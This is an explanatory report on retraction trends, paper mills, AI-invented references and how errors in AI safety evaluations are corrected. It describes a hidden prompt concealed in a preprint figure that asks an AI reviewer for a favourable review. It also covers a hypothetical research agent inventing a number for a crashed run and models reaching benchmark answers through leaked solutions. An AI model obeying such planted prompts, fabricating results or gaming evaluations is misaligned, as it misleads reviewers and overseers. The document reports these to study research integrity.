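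Even a real fall in the lag would not show that people catch a larger share of flawed papers, because they might only catch the same ones sooner. Better detection also finds flaws in old papers. A median lag of 21 years means that about half of the retractions of papers from 1992 came in 2013 or later, when readers had PubPeer and plagiarism-detection software. A method that works equally well on papers of any age raises retractions in every cohort by the same proportion, so the growth rate from one cohort to the next does not change. Better detection steepens the curve only if it favours newer papers. It probably does, since editors can still reach the authors and ask for their data, but the part of the improvement that applies equally to older papers does not add to the growth, which makes it harder to attribute the entire 36-fold rise to detection.

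### Errata as a control for scrutiny

Comparing fields that receive similar scrutiny is a better way to separate misconduct from detection. Richardson and colleagues compared six closely related subfields of RNA biology, using papers from 2002 to 2022. They treated errata as a measure of how often people recheck a field's papers.

Errata stayed between 1.5% and 2.5% of papers in every subfield, but retractions varied much more. About 0.1% of papers on the gene-editing method CRISPR-Cas9 were later retracted. Retraction rates peaked at about 1% for transfer RNA and cancer, 2.5% for circular RNAs, and 4% both for long non-coding RNAs and for microRNAs and cancer. In those last two subfields, retractions became more common than errata.

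This is the best control found so far. If people check all six literatures about equally, scrutiny alone can't explain a fortyfold difference in retractions. The pattern also fits what researchers know about paper mills. *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise* (Richardson, 2025) suggests that mills prefer fields where they can fill a template with new combinations of elements, such as another microRNA and another type of cancer.

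Fanelli treats errata as a measure of sloppiness, so he takes a flat rate to suggest that scientists are behaving no worse. Richardson and colleagues instead use errata to measure scrutiny, and think a similar rate suggests that readers are looking equally hard. The errata rate depends on both sloppiness and scrutiny, as well as on how willing journals are to print corrections, so it supports either argument only if the other influences stay constant.

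Errata also don't control for targeted searches for fraud. They mostly come from ordinary rereading, often by a paper's own authors. People who hunt for fraud look for other things, such as the same image in unrelated papers or a gene sequence that doesn't match its label. They have also concentrated on microRNAs and long non-coding RNAs because they already suspected mills there. Jennifer Byrne, who co-wrote the study, has examined RNA biology for years, according to Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’* (2025). Such searches can lead to many retractions without producing errata. But they would have to be extremely uneven across topics to explain the whole gap. If fraud hunters were four times as likely to catch a fake paper on microRNAs as one on CRISPR, a tenfold difference would remain.

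Errata also can't rule out differences between editors. In research on long non-coding RNAs and on microRNAs and cancer, some journals have retracted more than 10% of their papers and others almost none. Some of that variation may come from paper mills targeting particular journals, and some from journals declining to act. Finally, the comparison between fields is good evidence that some have much more fraud than others, but it doesn't measure how fast fraud has grown.

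### Using the same detector for every year

Applying the same test to papers of all ages can measure growth in misconduct separately from changes in search effort. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper mill papers and as many presumably genuine ones. They then ran it on 2.6 million cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024.

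The model flagged 9.87% of the papers. The flagged share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. More searching can't explain this increase, because the model screened every year's papers equally. The share doubled about every five years, close to the growth rate of retractions per paper in science as a whole.

A flag means only that a paper's wording resembles known mill products. In two tests, the model wrongly flagged about 1% and 4% of genuine papers, so the flags from the early 2000s could all be false alarms. There are too many flags from the early 2020s for all of them to be false alarms. Correcting the 15% flagged share for false alarms, and for the 13% of mill papers the model missed, gives a true share of roughly 13–16%.

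That calculation assumes the model makes mistakes as often on ordinary papers as it did in the tests, which is uncertain. Its examples of genuine papers came mainly from four prestigious journals and from Nordic and Taiwanese researchers. It might be more likely to flag an honest but formulaic paper from a hospital elsewhere. However, the model flagged about 72% of 873 papers that other researchers had criticised for wrong gene sequences or cell lines, although it had no information about those errors.

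The model may also miss older mills that used other templates, because most of its training examples came from 2013 to 2023. This would exaggerate the increase, as Scancar and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, their result is the strongest evidence that the number of fraudulent papers has grown, at least in cancer research. The trend would reverse only if the model had missed a very large number of fake papers from the early 2000s, before the first reports of mill activity.

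### How fast are paper mills growing?

Richardson and colleagues estimated the growth of paper mills more directly. They combined lists of suspected mill products that experts had compiled, which gave them 32,786 papers. The number of suspected papers doubled every 1.5 years, far faster than the number of retracted papers, which doubled every 3.3 years. The two rates imply:

- suspected mill papers: ln 2 / 1.5 = 0.462 a year
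- retracted papers: ln 2 / 3.3 = 0.210 a year
- retractions per suspected paper: 0.210 − 0.462 = −0.252 a year

If both trends are real, the share caught halves about every ln 2 / 0.252 = 2.75 years, falling to a sixteenth of its original level after eleven years. Retractions would be rising exponentially while journals fell further behind.

The list of suspected papers also grows with detection effort, because experts can list only the papers they find, and there are now more experts with more tools. Richardson and colleagues accept that changes in detection effort could produce a spurious trend, and that systematic fraud might always have been large in scale. Richardson also notes that the list has "definite biases across fields and time".

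For this bias to be strong enough that the share caught stayed constant, the proportion of mill papers that experts list would have to double every 2.75 years from one cohort to the next, a twelvefold rise over a decade. That could happen if almost nobody could recognise older mill papers. It seems less likely for methods that work on both old and new papers, such as searching for "tortured phrases", the strange wording that results when software paraphrases a text to hide plagiarism. The true doubling time of mill output is therefore probably longer than 1.5 years, but nobody knows by how much.

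The list is more informative about editors. Every paper on it has already attracted an expert's suspicion, so the share retracted is an estimate of how often editors act on such suspicion. Journals had retracted 8,589, or 28.7%, of the 29,956 suspected papers that Richardson and colleagues could find in OpenAlex. They had retracted a similar share, 34.1%, of 2,213 papers that shared images with other papers, even though such sharing means the studies can't have happened as described. Richardson's team expects journals to eventually retract only about 25% of suspected mill papers.

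A long-run share of 25% is hard to reconcile with a share that halves every 2.75 years. The conflict is partly due to different numerators. The halving share compares retractions of every kind, including those for honest error, with suspected mill papers, while the 25% counts only retractions of the suspected papers. The 25% is the better estimate of how often journals act on suspicion, and the halving is best read as a warning about the direction of the trend.

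PubPeer comments offer a rough check on whether editors have become more responsive. The number of papers with comments doubles every 3.6 years, slightly more slowly than the number of retracted papers, so the ratio of retracted to commented papers is growing by less than 2% a year. If comments are a fair measure of detection, most of the recent rise in retractions comes from more flawed papers or from more people finding them, and little of it comes from editors' growing willingness to act.

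The evidence suggests that the causes of the growth changed over time. Up to about 2012, much of it probably came from journals retracting papers for the first time and from new grounds for retraction. Since then, mass-produced fraud has clearly become a large part of the growth, at least in the fields that paper mills prefer. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes, and Venturini et al. and Zhou et al. both state that their data can't separate misconduct from detection. To measure the contributions directly, investigators would need to check a random sample of papers from each year for the same faults.

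### Retractions by the hundred

Fanelli's finding that retractions per journal had barely increased no longer describes how journals retract papers. In 2023, for the first time since a spike around 2010, most retractions came in batches of more than ten from the same journal on the same day. The earlier spike came almost entirely from IEEE conference papers.

The largest batches of retractions came from Hindawi. Scancar and colleagues report that after buying Hindawi, Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected paper-mill articles and closed 19 journals over two years. In Oppenlaender's comparison of ten publishers, Hindawi has 11,486 of the 46,087 retractions and IEEE has 10,094. Together they account for 47%, so a large part of the retractions at these publishers came from two clean-ups.

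Smaller batches continued in 2025. Elsevier's journal Heliyon issued 612 notices retracting 620 articles, up from 24 retractions in 2024, according to RetractBASE. Those notices were about 9% of all the retraction notices the database recorded for the year. Retractions also rose sharply at International Wound Journal and the Journal of Intelligent & Fuzzy Systems.

A batch can reflect all three factors at once. Mills produce papers in bulk and place them with cooperative editors, so the flawed papers are already clustered when they appear. Richardson and colleagues identified 45 editors with suspicious records at the journal PLOS ONE, 0.25% of its total. These editors had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of those it later retracted. An investigator who discovers such a group detects hundreds of papers at once, and the publisher then in effect makes one decision about all of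 them.

This makes differences between publishers hard to interpret. Hindawi's retraction rate is about 80 times Elsevier's, but it didn't necessarily publish 80 times as much fraud per paper. Scancar and colleagues' model flagged 39,753 cancer papers at Elsevier. Even if 30% are false alarms, the remaining 28,000 or so are more than four times the 6,520 retractions that Oppenlaender counts for Elsevier in every field since 1997. If the model is even roughly right, a large part of the gap comes from how thoroughly each publisher has investigated its own journals. Openness also matters. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at PLOS, told Retraction Watch that the study used PLOS data partly because PLOS names its editors and allows bulk access to its articles.

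Batches also make the growth curve less certain than the number of retractions suggests. Ten thousand retractions would be strong evidence of a general trend if each came from a separate inquiry, but if they all came from one company's inquiry, they would mostly show when that company acted and how many bad papers it had. Counting investigations as well as papers would help, because Heliyon's 620 articles might then count as one case or a few, but no such count exists for the whole period.

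Journals can retract a batch of papers long after they discover a problem. Concerns about paper mills at Bioengineered, a Taylor & Francis journal, date back to 2021, when the journal began to investigate a surge in submissions and requests to change authors. The publisher put warnings on more than 1,000 articles in 2025. Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) reports that the journal retracted another 119 in October 2026. The October 2025 data used to calculate the 5.6-year doubling time therefore don't include these retractions.

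## How much AI-generated misconduct is in published research?

Nobody can count AI-generated misconduct directly, because a well-made fake looks like an ordinary paper, so researchers count traces instead. The best-studied trace is the invented reference, a citation of a work that doesn't exist. Estimates of the share of 2025 papers containing at least one invented reference range from about 0.2% to several percent. By comparison, journals have retracted only 0.12% of papers from 2021 for any reason. However, these estimates are a poor measure of fraud, because most invented references probably come from carelessness, and a fabricator who checks the bibliography leaves none.

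### Fabrication, carelessness and AI agents

A researcher who asks a chatbot to make up patient data and publishes the result has committed misconduct by any official definition. US federal rules, for instance, cover fabrication, falsification and plagiarism committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, regardless of the tool used. They exclude honest error.

Anthropic tested how often AI models produce content that someone could use fraudulently. Its own Claude Opus 4.6 did so about 1% of the time and Grok-3 did so more than 30% of the time, according to Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper*. These rates are of little use for estimating how much fraud there is, since anyone who wants fake data can pick the model that refuses least.

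It is harder to say whether failing to check an AI system's output is misconduct. An author may ask a chatbot to format a reference list and not notice that it has altered some titles. That is normally an honest error, but it could be reckless if the author knew that chatbots do this and didn't check. An investigator would have to prove recklessness. Scholars are still debating the question, according to *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026). Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik, who study research ethics, propose treating an invented reference as fabrication when the references serve as the paper's data, as they can in a literature review.

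Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% copied ready-formatted references without checking them.

Editors can retract a paper without deciding whether anyone is to blame, since honest error is also grounds for retraction. In May 2026 the Journal of Medical Ethics retracted a high school student's paper that cited non-existent works. Retraction Watch reported that the student had used AI to identify sources and hadn't verified them. Sweden's national misconduct board, by contrast, dismissed a case about a book that allegedly contained invented references. The book's author denied fabricating any and attributed the errors to ordinary editing mistakes. Retractions over invented references therefore probably include many cases that no university would call misconduct.

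AI research agents, which run experiments, analyse the results and write them up with little human help, create a further problem. If a run crashes and the agent fills the empty cell in the results table with a plausible number, the paper contains fabricated data even though no person made it up. Misconduct rules apply to people, so an investigator could only ask whether the person who submitted the paper was reckless not to check the agent's logs. An editor could still retract the paper. But the logs may be the only evidence of where the number came from, and readers seldom see them, so a study of published papers can't distinguish an agent's fabrication from a person's.

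### Invented references

References are easier to check than other text because a cited work either exists or doesn't. In the largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and searched for each title in OpenAlex and a similar catalogue, Semantic Scholar. They then used a language model to discard references to non-academic sources and repair garbled titles, and looked up the remaining references in Google Scholar.

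Some references failed to match even before chatbots existed, because of formatting errors or obscure sources. Zhao and colleagues therefore use the failure rate up to late 2022 as a baseline and count only the excess above it. If 1% of references had failed before and 1.4% failed now, they would attribute 0.4% to AI. By August 2025 the excess was:

- 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints
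- 0.27% in PubMed Central, a library of biomedical journal articles
- 0.39% on arXiv, a preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science
- 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in the social sciences and law

This comes to about 147,000 invented references in 2025, if the trend up to August continued to the end of the year. The method can't show that any particular reference is fake, and anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate the estimate. But the arXiv subfields with the most AI-assisted writing tend to have the most unmatched references, which suggests AI is a major cause.

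Other teams counted affected papers instead of references. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million papers in PubMed, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Naddaf and Quill, writing for Nature, used an AI tool to rank about 4,000 publications from five large publishers, and Nature's reporters checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Sakai and colleagues examined nearly 18,000 papers from three computer science conferences.

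| Team | Sample | Papers from 2025 with an invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | PubMed | 0.22% |
| Naddaf and Quill | five large publishers, all subjects | 1.6% |
| Sakai and colleagues | computer science conferences | 2.6% |

Part of this spread comes from differences in the papers studied, since computer scientists use AI heavily, but more of it probably comes from how the teams tested them. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one invented reference had risen by 2 percentage points or more in each of their four collections. One of these was PubMed Central, which overlaps heavily with PubMed, so the two teams' results differ about tenfold on similar papers. Topaz and colleagues used AI to separate real fabrications from formatting differences such as shortened titles, and such a strict filter may also throw out some real fabrications.

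A loose filter also flags genuine references. Of the 100 publications that Nature checked, 65 had a reference to a work that didn't seem to exist, while the suspicious references in 22 others turned out to be genuine. The other 13 were unclear, in some cases because they cited regional journals in languages other than English. Nature didn't check the few hundred other publications that the tool flagged as risky, so 1.6% is more likely to be too low than too high for these publishers.

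The trend in AI-generated misconduct is clearer than its level. Topaz and colleagues found an invented reference in 1 in 2,828 papers from 2023, 1 in 458 from 2025 and 1 in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026. Between 2023 and 2025, the share grew at a continuous rate of ln(2,828 / 458) / 2 = 0.91 a year, so it doubled about every nine months, while retraction incidence takes four to six years to double. This growth can't last long, because nearly every paper would have an invented reference after eight more doublings, or about six years.

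Few of the affected papers look like complete fakes. In PubMed Central, the share of papers in which at least half the references failed to match rose by only 0.018 percentage points, compared with 1.43 points for papers in which up to a tenth failed. Zhao and colleagues think authors are accepting a chatbot's suggestions, some real and some invented, without checking them all. These authors also tend to be inexperienced. Last authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. An invented reference may sometimes be a sign of a paper mill, but nobody knows how often.

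Evidence on whether journals catch invented references seems contradictory. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into PubMed Central and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published versions. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) also documents invented references that survived peer review at leading conferences. Yet Joe Shockman, whose company built the tool that Nature used, says it flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work.

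Both can be true if journals reject papers with invented references more often than they repair them. Zhao and colleagues followed only preprints that a journal had accepted. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the Review of International Political Economy, told Nature that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Some of those papers may since have gone to journals that don't check references.

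### Traces that are harder to count

Authors sometimes paste a chatbot's text into a paper without deleting phrases such as "as an AI language model". Anyone can search for these phrases, and a match is strong evidence that nobody read the text carefully, unless the paper is about chatbots and quotes them. Retraction Watch keeps a public list of papers and peer reviews with evidence of ChatGPT writing. A list like this can't show how common such writing is, because nobody knows how many papers its contributors searched. The phrases are also easy to delete, so a search finds only the most careless authors.

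In a formulaic paper, an author takes a public health dataset, such as the US survey NHANES, picks one possible risk factor and one disease, and reports a correlation between them. A dataset with 50 risk factors and 100 diseases has 5,000 such pairs, and about 250 of them would pass the usual 5% significance test even if none of the risk factors had any effect. AI makes these papers quick to write, and in October 2026 a Retraction Watch headline described AI "flooding medical journals with 'meaningless' research".

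Investigators can look for a sudden surge in papers that apply one template to one dataset, but counting all of these papers as AI-generated misconduct would be a mistake. Investigators can't tell from a surge which papers involved AI, and it may include honest work by people who have just discovered a free dataset. Many formulaic papers also break no misconduct rule, since the data are real and the authors did run the analysis.

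The method that has worked best so far is looking for duplicated images, as Bik, Casadevall and Fang did in their survey, but a newly generated picture of cells has no duplicate to find. Developers can train software to recognise generated images, but it may not work on the next image generator. In *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies*, the publisher MDPI attributes 15% of the retractions in 2025 to image or data manipulation. It also reports an overall decrease in such cases, which it credits to journals' screening tools. Another possible explanation is that fabricators have switched from copying images to generating them, and we can't determine from retraction counts which explanation is correct.

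Hidden prompts are instructions that an author conceals in a manuscript in case a reviewer gives it to a chatbot. Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found a request for a "balanced but ultimately good review" in a preprint's figure, in tiny type the same colour as the graph. The journal Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering, which had published the paper, has retracted it, Retraction Watch reported in November 2026. Software can extract text that readers would not see and search it for typical commands, but it will miss unusual wording and text stored as part of an image. It will also wrongly flag papers that discuss hidden prompts.

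One retraction can't support a prevalence estimate, but this one is strong evidence of intent, because matching the colour of an instruction to a graph must have been deliberate. Although the author plainly meant to deceive, a hidden prompt isn't obviously fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, so it fits the official definition of misconduct poorly. Invented references look like fabrication, but often there is no intent to deceive.

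### Are invented references disappearing?

A headline in Retraction Watch's weekly reading list of 28 November 2026 read "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". The best evidence for this is *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026). The paper repeated a 2023 experiment in which ChatGPT wrote short literature reviews and 55% of its citations were fake. Given the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, although some models still did.

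The literature will take longer to change than the models Queen and Zou tested, because papers can take months to appear and some authors use older models. The most recent figures for published papers, from early 2026, were still rising at about the same pace as before. They seem likely to fall in the next year or two if the new models are as reliable in ordinary use as they were in the test.

The number of papers with invented references could fall without any fall in AI-generated misconduct. That number equals the number of papers containing unchecked AI output times the share of those papers in which the output includes an invented reference. If the number of papers with unchecked output grew by 50% a year while the share halved each year, the number with invented references would fall by 25% a year (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). Anyone who relied on that figure would wrongly conclude that authors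 were becoming more careful.

The share of AI-assisted papers with invented references may have increased in 2024. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but invented references rose most steeply from the middle of 2024. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects newer tools that search for sources and insert citations automatically. If so, the nine-month doubling time exaggerates the growth of unchecked AI use.

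Screening can also remove invented references, which are evidence of unchecked AI use, without stopping authors from using AI text unchecked. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, offers a classifier that can flag suspect references as a model writes them. Sage and Taylor & Francis told Nature that they may ask for a revision when an invented reference doesn't affect a paper's conclusions. The author can then delete the reference and publish the rest of the text unchecked. Automated checks also can't easily catch real references that don't support the claims they're cited for, which Zhao and colleagues consider a more common problem than invented references.

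The audit by Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so it could miss an invented reference that enough authors had copied from one another. They found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only as citations.

Publishers can keep retracting papers for a sign of misconduct long after new papers have stopped containing it. In October 2026, IOP Publishing retracted nearly 100 conference papers for tortured phrases, according to Retraction Watch. Modern chatbots can reword a passage without producing such phrases.

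### Retractions that name AI

Searches for retractions involving AI will mostly find papers about AI rather than papers written by it. *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* (2026) reviewed 335 retracted journal articles about AI or machine learning. Only two of the retraction notices mentioned that the authors had conceded using AI to prepare the article. The most common reason for retraction was compromised peer review, and 82% of the articles came from special issues. The largest group, 148 articles, appeared in 2022, and ChatGPT wasn't available until the end of November that year, so the review provides more evidence about special issues than about the use of chatbots.

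A single paper can cause the same confusion. In 2026 a psychology journal retracted a study of how generative AI affects people's confidence at work, because its author refused to share the data. A keyword search would count this as an AI retraction, although AI was only the study's topic.

No published breakdown gives a reliable total for retractions that name AI-generated content as a reason. MDPI came close when it sorted 2025 retractions by the reasons in the Retraction Watch Database. It attributed 43% to compromised peer review or paper mills and 23% to citation problems. Some notices in the citation group mentioned non-existent works, but MDPI gave no separate figure for them or for AI-generated text.

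MDPI also explains why such a figure would be hard to produce. A single paper may contain AI-generated text and manipulated citations and have passed a fake peer review. MDPI files it under the most serious offence, in this case the fake peer review, so the AI-generated text is not counted. Publishers also word some notices vaguely because they fear legal claims.

The Retraction Watch Database can list several reasons for one retraction, which avoids part of this problem. Its closest reason to AI-generated misconduct is computer-aided or computer-generated content, which also covers the nonsense papers that simpler software produced years before ChatGPT. Some researchers want integrity databases to add a separate category for fabricated references, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*.

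Even a perfect code would capture only the cases that editors choose to retract, and editors treat the same fault differently. The International Dental Journal corrected a paper in March 2026 after a computer scientist found that it cited a garbled version of his preprint. A co-author said the citation came from a chatbot and didn't affect the conclusions. Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial in which at least nine of 31 references were non-existent or wrong, after its authors, who were the journal's editors, couldn't resolve the publisher's questions.

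Far more papers contain invalid references than are retracted. Nature's rate of 1.6%, applied to the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, gives more than 110,000 with an invalid reference. Journals issued a little over 9,000 retraction notices that year, for all reasons and for papers of any age. Many of the 110,000 would deserve only an erratum, so not all of them are missing retractions. But with so many of these papers, a small change in how editors handle them could multiply the number of AI-related retractions.

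The lag between publication and retraction is also poorly known. *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* reports a median of 550 days, but only for papers about AI. For papers with AI-generated content, there are only individual cases, such as the editorial and the student's paper, which lasted about six and eight months. Short lags are expected so far, because invented references became common only in 2024. If the usual lag of about 2.4 years applies, half of the retractions of papers from mid-2024 will come after the end of 2026. In that case, retractions over AI-generated content will keep rising for a few years, even if authors start checking everything now.

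### Three withdrawals out of 722

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal AI model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. That is 0.4%, more than three times the 0.12% of papers from 2021 that journals have retracted, but the ratio doesn't measure how reliable the model's mathematics is compared with published science.

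The two percentages cover different periods. OpenAI's withdrawals came within a day, while journals had about four years to retract papers from 2021 and almost never retract a paper the day after it appears. Extrapolating from the first day would not give a better comparison, because three withdrawals a day would remove all 722 manuscripts in eight months.

The three withdrawals also all stem from the sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript. The other two used a construction that depended on it. One mistake is not enough to estimate a rate. If mistakes of this kind occur independently, seeing one is compatible with an expected number from about 0.03 to 5.6.

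The manuscripts hadn't been through a journal, either. Reviewers and editors reject many flawed papers and have others corrected before publication, and none of those count as retractions. OpenAI's manuscripts are more like preprints, whose authors often find mistakes after posting them.

OpenAI also decided for itself what to withdraw. It revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting statements in some and fixing an outdated citation in one. An independent editor might have issued errata for most of these and perhaps retracted one or two. OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of 722 manuscripts in total, or 2.4%, so the rate depends heavily on which revisions are counted.

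A sign error also isn't misconduct. If a human mathematician had made it, people would call it an honest mistake, and withdrawing the work within a day would be unusually good practice.

A fair comparison would follow the 722 manuscripts for several years, alongside mathematics preprints posted in the same month. It would count each underlying error once and apply the same withdrawal rule to both groups. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expects more errors to turn up.

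### Limiting the number of papers

On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. It called the cap a stopgap in its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more thin papers of narrow scope. Some computer science conferences have also imposed caps, according to Retraction Watch.

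A cap reduces the number of papers in which something can go wrong, but it doesn't directly change the share that are flawed. It also affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers in a month, and they may not be the main source of the problem. Many researchers whose papers contain invented references had published little or nothing before 2023, although their output has since grown much faster than that of comparable researchers. Someone who posts one careless paper a month stays within the limit. arXiv has a separate penalty for such cases: it bans authors for one year if they submit AI output they haven't checked.

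The cap could still help indirectly, by giving moderators more time for each paper. In the period that Zhao and colleagues studied, moderators were more likely to reject manuscripts with invented references, but an estimated 78.8% of the invented references got past them. However, submissions reached a record 42,152 in October, the first month of the cap, Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

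## How are errors in AI safety evaluations corrected?

A journal editor can retract a paper that contains invented references, but most AI safety evaluations are not published in journals. The organisations that run them publish the results on their own websites and decide for themselves whether to correct them. Some of their corrections are more informative than most retraction notices, while others consist only of a changed number on a web page.

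### Where evaluations appear

Developers publish most of their safety evaluations in system cards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, before release, specialist teams test the model and write a report, which a separate team called Alignment Stress Testing then criticises. This internal review is the closest equivalent to peer review, but the reviewers work for Anthropic. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about which safety standard the model needs.

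Developers also have to judge their own unexpected results. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports a score of 0.868 for handling hateful content. In a footnote, it attributes the score to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI could publish it without convincing anyone outside the company, whereas a journal's reviewers would have had to accept it first.

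Outside evaluators also publish reports and decide on their own corrections. Some evaluations are published as preprints. A preprint server keeps the old version when authors post a new one, but it has no editor responsible for retracting work that the authors still defend.

Correcting errors in a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, depends on whoever maintains it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported loopholes in the airline section of τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The maintainers hadn't incorporated a fix by February 2026, so Anthropic left the airline results out of the Opus 4.6 system card.

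### The faults in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers have used since August 2024 to compare AI models. Each problem comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads the issue description and the code, then writes a fix that must pass hidden tests.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to correct the original SWE-bench of 2023, in which it had found many faulty problems. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original problems, with three engineers checking each one, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reported that this review had missed many faulty problems. The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

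OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. In one problem, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

OpenAI audited only problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If the rest are sound, a model that can't guess what the faulty tests require should score at most about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, as we would expect near such a ceiling.

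The other fault is that models may have seen the problems and their solutions in training, because both are public. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

Later scores add to this suspicion. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, according to *Overview*, an online summary of its system card. That leaves only about 30 failures, so the model must have passed at least 50 of the 82 faulty problems. It may have memorized the answers or been very good at guessing what the tests required.

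Developers use SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, as evidence about safety. OpenAI tracks progress in autonomous programming under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 system card includes a hard subset of the benchmark among its tests for dangerous autonomy. Tests that reject correct solutions make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. Memorised answers make it look more capable, so the net error could go in either direction.

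OpenAI took 18 months to find the faults in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had made, and it explained them in detail, with examples. The benchmark is still available. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and uses only the 484 problems it could validate on its own systems.

### A statistical mistake at METR

METR is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Its best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the calculation and explained it in a longer post 17 days later (METR, 2026).

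METR models the chance of success as σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*)), where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon, and β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ is S-shaped and equals one half when *t* = *h*. The values of *h* and β should be those that make the observed successes and failures most likely, but METR's code also included a penalty on β² (regularisation), which made every curve slightly too flat.

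A curve that is too flat exaggerates the time horizon of a strong model. Suppose a model completes 80% of two-hour tasks. The formula then gives *h* = 2 × 4^(1/β) hours, which is 11.3 hours if β is 0.8 and 14.5 hours if β is 0.7. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it has little data for estimating the far end of the curve.

Removing the penalty lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The penalty had tended to understate the time horizons of weak models, so the mistake also made progress look faster than it was. The correction was still small compared with the uncertainty METR already reported, which is often a factor of two in both directions, so a journal would probably have published it as an erratum.

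METR corrected its own work but didn't say who noticed the mistake. It introduced the time horizon in March 2025, so the mistake may have lasted up to a year. The correction appears as one line in a list of updates on the results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and again in a progress report (METR, 2026). The longer post plots each model's time horizon before and after the fix. METR has also published its code and data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

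### Changelogs in system cards

Anthropic lists corrections in a changelog at the front of its system cards. Most are minor. For example, on 17 February 2026 it lowered one Opus 4.6 score from 53.1% to 53.0% because better software for detecting cheating had caught three cases the old software missed.

On 6 March, the same kind of check led to two corrections to Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. For the test with a single copy of the model, Anthropic found three more answers that the model had reached in an unintended way. It marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the test with several copies working together, Anthropic found 11 such answers. It blocked the leaked solutions and reran those problems, and the model still solved eight. That score fell by 0.24 points, but marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered it by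 almost 0.9.

On the same day, Anthropic also corrected its 17-day-old *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company marked nine answers wrong, and the single-copy score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%.

Other entries correct statements rather than scores, and some of these matter more. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on both the public training problems and the public test problems of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test, but the model's *System Card* (2025) originally stated that it was trained only on the former. Anthropic corrected the statement on 24 November 2025 and noted that the reported scores came from a different set of problems, on which it hadn't trained the model.

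The day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation it had attributed to the wrong model. It also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside evaluator, to match the latest version of Eleos's report. Outside testing is therefore only a partial safeguard when the developer summarises the results.

The correction most relevant to safety is in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion report on the same model. Three days after publication, Anthropic revised a passage about red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat a safeguard. The new wording specifies that testers examined one key component of Anthropic's monitoring system rather than the whole system. Anthropic labeled the change a clarification in the changelog, but it narrows the claim about how much was tested.

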